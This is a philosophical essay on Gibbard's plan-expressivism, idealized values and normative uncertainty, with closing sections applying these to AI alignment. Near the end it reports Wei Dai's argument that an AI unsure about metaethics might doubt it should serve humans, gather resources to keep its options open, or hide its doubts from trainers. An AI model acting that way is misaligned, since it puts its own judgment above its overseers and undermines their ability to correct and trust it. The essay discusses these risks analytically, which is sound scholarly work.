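None of this helps Hera find out whether her own judgments are any good. One natural answer is that she should trust whatever she would judge under ideal conditions. Gibbard discusses this idea in *Reconciling Our Aims* (2008), based on the Tanner Lectures he gave at Berkeley in 2006. As Lenman explains in a review of the book, to have the intuition that suffering matters is to give suffering weight in one's plans, confident that one would still do so in ideal conditions for planning. Gibbard denies that this is simply an empirical prediction for psychologists to check, because which conditions are ideal is itself a planning question.

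Other philosophers define value by ideal responses. On one version, which Joe Carlsmith calls idealizing subjectivism, something is valuable for a person because an idealized version of her would value it. Once such a theorist has listed the ideal conditions, such as full information and a calm frame of mind, the only remaining question is the psychological one of what she would value under them. For Gibbard, calling the conditions ideal is already a decision to trust what one would think in them. In his example, someone may know exactly how new friends would change what she laughs at. When she judges that this would improve or degrade her sense of humour, she is deciding whether to respond as she would after the change.

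In *Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes*, Kurth (2014) explains why Gibbard thinks purely formal conditions aren't enough to make a judge trustworthy. A perfectly coherent Caligula could know all the facts, reflect on them dispassionately and still favour cruelty. So Gibbard also requires the judge to have a normal mental constitution. He admits that nobody can spell out the right constitution without settling "by fiat basic controversies over how to plan".

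This means Hera can't use ideal conditions as a neutral test of her values, because she first has to decide which conditions to trust. But a theorist who defines value by ideal responses also has to choose the conditions, and a bad choice could commit him to counting Caligula's values as correct. On Gibbard's account, that choice is at least a normative one, open to argument like any other.

### Socrates and Mortis

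Daskal thinks the theory still can't describe some mistakes that it makes sense for a person to make. In one case, which he takes from Gibbard, Socrates is in his cell, choosing between fleeing Athens and drinking hemlock. Suppose that after ideal reflection Socrates would choose to drink, while his wife Xanthippe would choose to flee. Xanthippe plans for the case of being Socrates. Gibbard advises looking for people one can trust and planning as they do. If she were Socrates, it would make sense to trust the idealized Socrates, so the thing to plan is drinking. But when she asks directly what to do, she trusts her own idealized self, so the thing to do is flee. She concludes that Socrates planned well but acted wrongly.

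Daskal finds this incoherent, because a reason to trust an adviser about what to plan is equally a reason to trust that adviser about what to do. Kurth agrees about planners who doubt their own judgment. But if Xanthippe is confident, she can set her answer aside and ask what to plan for the case where she comes to doubt it, much as someone might plan for winning the lottery. Her two answers then apply to different cases, so they don't conflict. This saves Gibbard from contradiction but weakens what Xanthippe can say for Socrates, since she now endorses drinking only for a case in which she has lost confidence, and she hasn't lost it.

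The harder case is Mortis, a psychopath who would still prefer to murder after ideal reflection and who cannot identify a better adviser than his idealized self. Daskal argues that anyone planning for the case of being Mortis must defer to that adviser, which makes murder both the thing to do and the thing to plan. Yet the murder is still wrong, and Daskal thinks Gibbard has no plan left that could express this. If the critic instead plans for Mortis's situation but with her own mental constitution, she and Mortis are planning for different cases and no longer disagree. Daskal argues that plans to feel guilt or resentment don't help either, because someone with Mortis's constitution would defer to the same adviser about those feelings.

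Kurth answers that people judge planners as well as plans. They can grant that murder is the thing to do for Mortis and still call him mistaken, because his monstrous verdicts show that his judgment can't be trusted. Gibbard calls this taking a parochial stance, which means giving someone's judgments no weight in one's own planning. The drawback, according to Kurth, is that although people who take this stance can call Mortis wrong among themselves, telling him so would be browbeating.

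Gibbard's remark about torture suggests a simpler reply, that murder is not the thing to do even if one is Mortis. A plan for being Mortis is a decision about what to do in his place, not a psychological prediction of what one would do. Kurth mentions this reply but isn't sure that it works, because Gibbard says so little about planning for such extreme cases. Daskal would object that Mortis can't see why he should not murder. But Gibbard requires only that a plan use features the agent can recognize, and Mortis can recognize a murder even though he doesn't care that it is one.

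### Is anyone's own judgment safe from error?

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit argued that expressivism collapses into subjectivism, on the ground that people who sincerely call something wrong must believe that they disapprove of it. Suikkanen, in *The Subjectivist Consequences of Expressivism*, rejects that argument. Sincerely saying that grass is green may require believing that one believes it, but the sentence is still about grass. He offers a more modest argument, which any speaker can run for herself:

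1. Lying is wrong if and only if I can now correctly state "Lying is wrong."
2. I can correctly state it if and only if I can sincerely assert it.
3. I can sincerely assert it if and only if I disapprove of lying.
4. So lying is wrong if and only if I disapprove of lying.

The conclusion is awkward because it makes the speaker's own disapproval the best possible evidence that an act is wrong. It doesn't mean that "wrong" describes her attitudes, or that lying would become fine if she stopped disapproving.

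An expressivist will want to say that a sincere moral statement can be false, such as a racist's statement that it is wrong to give minorities equal rights. Suikkanen asks what "false" means here. If the expressivist means that the statement fails to match the moral facts, she has given up expressivism. If she is only expressing her support for equal rights, Suikkanen can't see how her attitude could make the racist's statement incorrect. But she doesn't have to claim that her attitude makes it incorrect. On Gibbard's view, calling a statement incorrect is itself a normative judgment, and her reasons for that judgment will be about the people who would lose their rights, not about her own attitudes.

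Peter Railton goes further in the 2022 volume, arguing that expressivism is a denial of orthodox subjectivism and suits a staunch objectivist especially well. Gibbard agrees that expressivism and objectivism fit together, but notes that expressivism alone doesn't supply standards of objectivity. A person adopts those standards when she starts making normative judgments.

Suikkanen's argument does point to a real difficulty about one's own errors. Blackburn explains the thought "I might be wrong" roughly as the thought that one's attitude might not survive improvements one would endorse. Andy Egan objected in *Quasi-Realism and Fundamental Moral Error* (2007) that some of a person's values may be stable enough to survive every such improvement. On Blackburn's account, she can think that someone else's stable values are wrong but not that her own are, so she would have a guarantee against deep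 error that she grants to nobody else.

In his reply to Railton, Gibbard calls himself "highly fallible, but not in every respect", since he is certain that he mustn't torture a person for amusement. He adds that even if people found a complete account of how to live and thought it beyond doubt, they would still need to understand what doubting it would be. His treatment of ideal conditions leaves room for such doubt, because someone who hasn't decided which changes would be improvements can suspect that even her most stable values are wrong. But if she has decided to trust her improved self about everything, she can't have this doubt, and Egan's asymmetry returns.

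### Does Gibbard end up a realist?

Schroeter and Schroeter think Gibbard falls short of realism in two places. First, Hera can say that *Zeus's* opinions are false, but a realist wants an explanation of how her own current opinions could be false. Second, a realist holds that everyone who understands "the thing to do" uses it to refer to the same property, however much their views differ.

They illustrate this second demand with Andy, whose only basic plan is to clasp hands as often as possible, and Greta, whose only basic plan is to count blades of grass. Both use "is zing" to express their plans. On Gibbard's account, the word means the same as "is the thing to do", so the realist expects it to pick out one property for both of them. But Andy's use of the word points only to hand-clasping, and Greta's only to grass-counting. Both may insist that everyone's word picks out the same property,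 but they will disagree about which property it is.

Gibbard thinks that identifying the property "ought" picks out is a task for ethics, not for the theory of meaning, just as chemists, not linguists, discovered that water is H2O. Schroeter and Schroeter reply that a theory of meaning should still explain why "water" picks out H2O for everyone who uses the word. They seem right that Gibbard has no such neutral explanation for "ought". He could hardly want one, since he thinks anyone who says which acts are the thing to do has already taken a side. They also concede that realists may fail to show that everyone uses "ought" for the same property, so their argument distinguishes Gibbard's view from realism but doesn't show that realism is true.

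Billy Dunaway, another contributor to the 2022 volume, instead thinks that whether a view is realist depends on how fundamental it takes its subject matter to be. Even if a quasi-realist can justifiably say everything a realist says about truth and properties, it doesn't follow that normativity is a fundamental part of reality. Gibbard finds this fairly plausible but has doubts about the test, because biologists think life is less fundamental than vitalists did, yet few people would call biologists anti-realists about life. He also asks what a fundamental property of being worth wanting would add. It makes sense to ask why pleasure is worth wanting, but asking why one should go for what is worth wanting seems empty.

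### When plans converge

If normative judgments are plans, and people can plan in any number of ways, we should expect widespread disagreement, and it is agreement that needs explaining. Schroeder (2018), in *Convergence in Plan*, distinguishes three kinds of explanation by their power, or "octane". High-octane explanations appeal to commitments that every rational thinker has, such as those of logic. Low-octane explanations appeal to causes such as evolution or culture. These might explain why nearly everyone condemns torture for fun, but they explain equally well why most people in history thought they owed less to those far away, a view Schroeder considers almost certainly false. A low-octane explanation of why people hold a view gives nobody a reason to hold it.

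Medium-octane explanations are meant to give a reason for an answer without making it a matter of logic. In noughts and crosses, for example, players converge on certain strategies because the others lose. Schroeder is mainly interested in judgments about meaning, which Gibbard also treats as plans. People agree on these far more than on morals, and a similar explanation would be that someone who used "steal" to mean giving a gift would fail to communicate. Gibbard would like an explanation of this sort but says he is stymied, because whether two people have communicated already depends on what their words mean.

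In his lectures, Gibbard looks for something similar in ethics. He starts from the aim of living together on terms that nobody could reasonably reject, which he takes from T. M. Scanlon. Gibbard proposes that an objection to a moral rule is unreasonable if the objector would have agreed to the rule under fair conditions. He takes fair conditions to be a veil of ignorance, behind which each person has an equal chance of turning out to be anyone. John Harsanyi had shown that these conditions lead to a form of utilitarianism. With *n* people whose utilities are *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, each person's expected utility is the average, (*u*₁ + … + *u*ₙ)/*n*, so a rational chooser picks the rules that make this average highest.

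Lenman objects by imagining a choice between two outcomes. In one, you have loads of fun and I have none. In the other, we both have a fair amount. If the amounts are 10 and 0 in the first and 4 and 4 in the second, the averages are 5 and 4, so people behind the veil would choose the outcome that leaves one person with nothing. Lenman therefore doubts that the veil represents fair conditions. John Rawls also used a veil of ignorance, but he gave the people behind it no probabilities, and in his version they choose what is best for the worst-off group.

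Gibbard has another argument for a single scale of aims that gives everyone's interests equal weight. If people keep separate aims, they can face a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone does worse by their own standards than they could have done together. Lenman imagines Troilus and Diomedes competing for Cressida while a demon offers each a choice of two buttons, cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each has a one-in-three chance of winning her. A man who defects alone raises his chance to one in two and leaves his rival with none, but if both defect, each has less than a one-in-three chance. Gibbard thinks such possibilities make separate aims incoherent. Lenman doubts that the mere possibility of such a demon gives rivals in love a reason to adopt a common aim.

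Connie Rosati, also writing in the 2022 volume, doubts that Gibbard's account captures what moral inquiry is like or what gives it authority. Even if it did, she thinks, his route to utilitarianism might persuade only people who already lean that way. The dispute over the veil of ignorance supports her suspicion, because Gibbard and Rawls disagree about which conditions are fair, and on Gibbard's own view that is another question about how to plan. Gibbard does try to weaken the intuitions against utilitarianism. He suggests, for example, that many judgments about killing one person to save several from a runaway trolley reflect squeamishness about killing at close quarters. But that can't explain why people object when one person gets all the fun.

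## How to choose the idealized values an AI should serve

Some proposals for aligning AI also depend on a choice of ideal conditions. The best known is coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI alignment, put forward in 2004. An AI that followed it would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, and would act on the wishes they would then share. People often misjudge what they want, so this seems safer than simply doing what they ask for today. But someone has to choose the procedure for idealizing people, and different procedures could produce different values.

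In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looked for an idealization procedure with a special claim to be the right one. He questions idealizing subjectivism, which had been roughly his own best guess about the nature of value. On this view, something is intrinsically valuable for a person if and only if, and because, she would have certain attitudes towards it after some idealization procedure. The "because" distinguishes the view from realism. A realist could say that a fully informed person would value friendship because she would see that it is valuable, whereas an idealizing subjectivist says that friendship is valuable for her because she would value it.

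The view allows for mistakes about what is valuable without appealing to any facts beyond a person's own psychology. In Carlsmith's example, Alfred wants his puppy Doggo to be happy, but Doggo is an unconscious robot built by aliens. If Alfred knew this, he would stop caring. His mistake is easy to correct because he has a clear aim and is only wrong about what serves it. Harriet's case is harder, because she wants a colleague to fail and suffer but wishes she didn't. Learning more about the colleague may not resolve this conflict, so the idealization procedure has to determine which desire survives.

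Carlsmith assumes that a person's desires, habits and beliefs are tangled together, with no separate part that contains her goals. If a machine had such a part and engineers knew where it was, they could read the goal there and make the machine more intelligent without changing it. For a person, the idealizing procedure has to produce definite values from the tangle. On this view, her real values are whatever the procedure produces, so nobody can test it by asking whether it preserved them.

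### Galaxy Joe

Most versions of the view give the idealized person full information. Carlsmith doubts that anything like a human being could hold that much, so he imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows him his ideal world, in which light bounces between tiny machines that are computing something no human has a concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is kind of like happiness, though probably not conscious, and warns that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculous mistake. By hypothesis, Carlsmith would agree if he went through the same idealization. He still has to ask whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or his values have gone wrong.

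One option is to choose the idealization procedure without consulting Carlsmith's attitudes. Full information is the natural candidate, since a fully informed person isn't missing any facts. But the order in which he learns them may matter. In ordinary life, a man might meet a woman who loves the Stoics and cryptocurrency, move to Delaware with her, and end up reading Seneca and spending his time with libertarians. If galaxy-sized minds develop in a similar way, there could be many fully informed versions of Carlsmith with different values. The facts also don't determine which desire Harriet should keep. A theorist can add further requirements, such as empathy or calm, but explaining why it is better to reflect calmly than in the heat of emotion requires a value judgment.

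Defining the right procedure as the one Carlsmith actually trusts raises several problems. He may be as torn about procedures as he is about everything else. Some writers favour a "moral parliament", in which representatives of different moral views bargain and vote, but how a person would set one up might depend on the weather or on what he had for breakfast. It is also unclear why his attitudes about procedures should overrule all his other attitudes. The definition also implies that he could never be wrong about which procedure to use. Yet some people would happily look at a pattern of pixels that reprograms whoever sees it, and others will want to say that they chose badly.

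The account is circular if idealized attitudes pick the procedure, as if the best voting system were the one that the best voting system would elect. So we can't just reply that these people wouldn't choose the pixels if they were more idealized. Requiring only that people approve of a procedure after going through it doesn't help either, because if someone brainwashes you into loving paperclips, you will probably be glad that he did. Extra checks raise other questions. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years while ten more check every step, and he asks who is checking the second ten and why there aren't a hundred copies.

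Carlsmith allows that many procedures might agree. Even if they don't, hardly any of the people he might become would want to eat bricks or torture cats, so he can call those things mistakes without choosing among those people. An AI could use this partial agreement to avoid outcomes that nearly every version of a person would reject. But it couldn't use it to decide whether to build galaxy Joe's machines, because the different Joes would disagree about that.

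### Choosing, and taking small steps

Carlsmith concludes that at some point people have to choose their values, because they can't discover all of them by finding out what another version of themselves would think. A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his own idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend can reject that self. Even if the friend would become like Voldemort under certain conditions, he still has to decide how to respond to that fact.

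One reader agreed in the comments that idealization fails as a definition of what is good, but defended it as a rule of thumb. The reader argued that people busy fending off catastrophe are in a bad position to work out what is good. They might do better to leave the question to versions of themselves in less danger, who could then decide how to idealize further. The reader hopes to avoid easy self-approval by taking "little baby steps each of which ratifies the next". Carlsmith replied that this seemed a reasonable version to defer to.

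This may be the most practical idea in the exchange for people designing an AI, since nobody has to specify galaxy Joe in advance. But it doesn't remove the need to choose. A person could approve of each small change just before making it and still end up with values she would have rejected at the start. The reader also concedes that even the early steps involve value judgments, because they can shift the balance between a person's conflicting desires or between the members of a group. The hard questions about which idealizations are best remain after the steps have dealt with the most urgent problems.

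### Carlsmith beside Gibbard

In 2023 Carlsmith published two essays on why anti-realists should bother with ethics. He treats ethics as an especially general form of deciding what to do, rather than as describing moral facts. This is very close to Gibbard's thesis that thinking what one ought to do is thinking what to do. Carlsmith's answer to his friend also fits Gibbard's view that to call conditions ideal is already to decide to trust what one would think in them. But Carlsmith doesn't mention Gibbard in these essays or in the one on idealized values, where he credits the philosopher Ruth Chang with inspiring his contrast between active and passive ethics. Nothing in the essays shows that Carlsmith or Gibbard influenced the other.

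Gibbard and Carlsmith both distinguish what a person values from what she feels. In *Seeing more whole*, the second of the 2023 essays, Carlsmith imagines a diner who is horrified to hear about a man who keeps his dog in a cramped crate. The diner then remembers that farmers treat pigs in much the same way, looks at his pork chop, and feels nothing. Carlsmith says that if the diner thinks it over and puts down the chop because of the pig's suffering, he does care about pigs, even if he still feels nothing. Gibbard's reaction to long hair was the reverse, a feeling of disapproval without the judgment. Carlsmith adds that people can't choose just any values. If a man says that his policy is to stab pencils into his eyes and blames weakness of will for never doing it, he doesn't really have that policy. Gibbard similarly infers from a weak-willed person's inaction that part of her never accepted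 the plan.

They also give similar explanations of why consistency matters. Carlsmith's example compares three worlds, which can be given illustrative numbers. In the first, ten people live in a utopia with a welfare of 90 each. In the second, the same people have 100 each, and there are also a thousand lizards with lives barely worth living, at 1 each. In the third, all the people and lizards have 3 each. A man prefers the second world to the first because it is better for the people and not bad for the lizards. He prefers the third to the second because it has a higher total (3,030 against 2,000), a higher average and more equality. But he also prefers the first to the third, which makes his preferences circular, although he says they never are.

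Carlsmith tells this man that he is wrong about what his policy is, because nobody can have all four of these features. He doesn't say that the man ought to care about consistency. Gibbard's model gives the same result, since no hyperplan fits all four claims.

The man in this argument contradicts himself only because he denies that his preferences go in a circle. If he admits that they do, someone could carry out his policy, as long as he also decides what to do when all three worlds are available. A hyperplan can also include this policy, because it only has to permit at least one option in each situation. So neither philosopher can reject circular preferences on grounds of consistency alone.

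Carlsmith and Gibbard differ mainly over what a choice achieves. Carlsmith says that people's choices partly make up what they value, and that some choices are in a sense infallible because they create a standard instead of trying to meet one. Gibbard doesn't think that planning to do something makes it the thing to do. They would therefore give different descriptions of an AI that wants only paperclips. Carlsmith thinks it need not be making any mistake relative to its own values. He accepts that "the AI shouldn't make paperclips" can be true when a hedonist says it, on some interpretations of "should", but he thinks this matters little. It matters more for Gibbard, because the hedonist can plan for the case of being that AI and disagree with it about what to do. But the AI wouldn't recognize her disagreement as a reason to stop, so Gibbard's view helps engineers who want it to stop no more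 than Carlsmith's does.

### Can an expressivist be unsure what she ought to do?

In *Realism and Rationality*, Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, raises two objections to views like these. He is writing about the rationalist community, an online movement devoted to reasoning well that includes many writers on AI alignment. Many of its members call themselves anti-realists, yet they say that people ought to revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, and treat other methods as incorrect. Garfinkel doubts that they are only cheering for Bayes' rule. He also finds expressivism implausible in general as an account of what people are trying to do when they make normative claims.

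This objection works better against Ayer than against Gibbard, who agrees that people do more than cheer. But Garfinkel also quotes the realist David Enoch, who describes a law student wondering whether to join a law firm or study philosophy. Enoch says that to someone in this position, it feels as though there is a best answer to discover rather than create. Gibbard can say that the student's reasons concern money, happiness and philosophy rather than her own act of deciding, but he can't say that anything independent of all planning makes one answer right. If deliberating makes it seem that something does, he has to treat that appearance as misleading.

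Garfinkel's other objection is that a committed anti-realist can't be uncertain about what she ought to do. Philosophers usually define normative uncertainty as uncertainty about normative facts, and the anti-realist believes there are none. Gibbard can reply that being unsure means being undecided, like a walker who leaves all 18 world-hyperplan pairs open. But people also have degrees of confidence, which a list of open pairs doesn't represent.

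The obvious repair is to give each pair a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Suppose a woman is wondering whether to eat pork. She is 90% confident that farmed pigs suffer badly. She gives a weight of 0.6 to a hyperplan that forbids eating pork if they do and permits it if they don't, and 0.4 to one that permits it either way. If her view of the facts doesn't affect her view of the plans, the weights multiply:

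| | Hyperplan forbids pork if pigs suffer | Hyperplan permits pork either way |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs suffer | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Pigs don't suffer | 0.06 | 0.04 |

"I ought not to eat pork" fits only the top left pair, so its weight is 0.54. If she becomes certain that pigs suffer, she drops the bottom row and divides the remaining weights by 0.9, which raises the statement's weight to 0.6. The same arithmetic applies to plans and facts.

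It is harder to say what state of mind a weight of 0.6 on a plan would be. Her 90% confidence that pigs suffer shows in what she expects to find and which bets she would take. But no discovery could settle a bet on a hyperplan, since no hyperplan is the actual one. The weight can't simply be the strength of a feeling either, because a single strength can't represent both her confidence that an act is wrong and the seriousness of the wrong. She could be almost certain that an act is slightly wrong, or faintly suspect that it is terribly wrong.

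Garfinkel describes how Andrew Sepielli (2012) tries to separate the two. In Sepielli's account, being extremely confident that an act is a little bit wrong corresponds to being extremely in favour of blaming people a little bit for it. Sepielli claims only that this state has a structure like that of uncertainty, and accepts that, strictly speaking, normative uncertainty is impossible if non-cognitivism is true. Garfinkel thinks that Krister Bykvist and Jonas Olson (2012) argue forcefully against even this limited claim. He also mentions the objection that degrees of favour don't seem to obey the axioms of probability. For example, the woman's weights on her two hyperplans must add up to 1, but she could be lukewarm both about blaming people who eat pork and about not blaming them.

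Perhaps the weight a person gives a plan is her estimate of how likely she is to settle on it after reflection. One of Carlsmith's examples counts against this. An altruist learns that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods or errors of logic, would turn her into an egoist. She can be certain that it would change her this way and still not know whether it would give her insight or brainwash her.

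A better answer for Gibbard would identify the weight by its role in action, as he does with the acceptance of norms. The woman might avoid pork when there is something else on the menu but eat it when refusing would offend her grandmother. But to hedge sensibly, she has to compare how bad it would be to eat pork if one plan is right with how bad it would be to give it up needlessly if the other is right. Hyperplans specify only which options are permitted, so Gibbard would need plans that also specify how much is at stake.

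### When the AI does the philosophy

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, thinks normative uncertainty could hinder alignment. In *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* (December 2025), Dai argues that nobody has solved metaethics, so anyone good at philosophy should be unsure about the nature of values. An AI that is unsure about this can't be certain that it should serve humans. If there are objective moral facts, perhaps it should follow them instead. If a being's real values are those it would reach on reflection, the AI may have real values that differ from ours. Dai thinks a competent AI in this position would gather resources and keep its options open until someone had solved moral philosophy.

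Dai therefore fears that training an AI to be aligned will distort its philosophy. The AI might hide its doubts, or it might adopt a strong form of anti-realism because that position fits best with being sure that serving humans isn't wrong. The second prediction fits expressivism less well than it fits error theory, which holds that all claims about what people should do are false. Gibbard's account doesn't settle whether an AI should serve humans, so an AI that accepted it would still have to decide.

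A commenter suggested having some systems do philosophical research, others use the results to plan on people's behalf, and others only follow instructions. This could avoid the conflict if developers built AI that way. But Dai's argument concerns systems whose philosophical beliefs can influence their actions, and Dai expects AI to be like that for the foreseeable future.

It is also unclear whether expressivism could be true of an AI's ethics. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, counts an AI as having an ethics of its own if it can work out moral principles for itself, form intentions based on them, and revise them when it finds inconsistencies. Lu argues that an AI could do all this without emotions or desires, so theories on which moral judgments express such states seem not to fit it.

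Lu cites Gibbard's 1990 book but doesn't discuss Gibbard's later theory, which seems to escape this objection. Lu explains how an AI could have intentions by drawing on Bratman, who treats intentions as plan-like states that organize action, and whose work prompted Gibbard to base his later theory on plans. So an AI that met Lu's conditions would already have something close to the state that Gibbard identifies with judging what to do. Gibbard's account of moral wrongness would be harder to apply to an AI, because it depends on feelings such as guilt, anger and a sense of obligation.

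Lu also warns that an expressivist AI could learn to maximize approval scores and so reproduce the prejudices of the people who gave them. That is a real danger, but it doesn't follow from expressivism. An AI that predicts what people will approve of is describing their attitudes, and on Gibbard's account, whether to do what they approve of is a further question.

Carlsmith now works at the AI company Anthropic but speaks only for himself in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. He points out that people use philosophy to extend their concepts to unfamiliar cases, as when they decide whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no objectively correct way to do this, but people can still want an AI to do it their way. Since people differ in this too, Carlsmith compares the question of whose way of doing philosophy an AI should use to that of whom it should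 be aligned with.

He doesn't think anyone has to solve metaethics first. He would begin with AIs that follow instructions and don't go rogue, and later use their help with the harder questions. We don't need subtle philosophy to see that an AI shouldn't kill everyone or lie about its motives. One commenter worried that AIs might overtake people in most areas while remaining bad at philosophy, and that by then it would be too late to stop.

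Carlsmith thinks philosophical mistakes about manipulation could do permanent damage. A superintelligent AI would have to judge which ways of influencing people are manipulative, including some that people can't understand. The egoist novel raised the same problem, but here the AI both chooses the book and decides whether it counts as brainwashing, and a bad choice may leave readers convinced that the AI was right.
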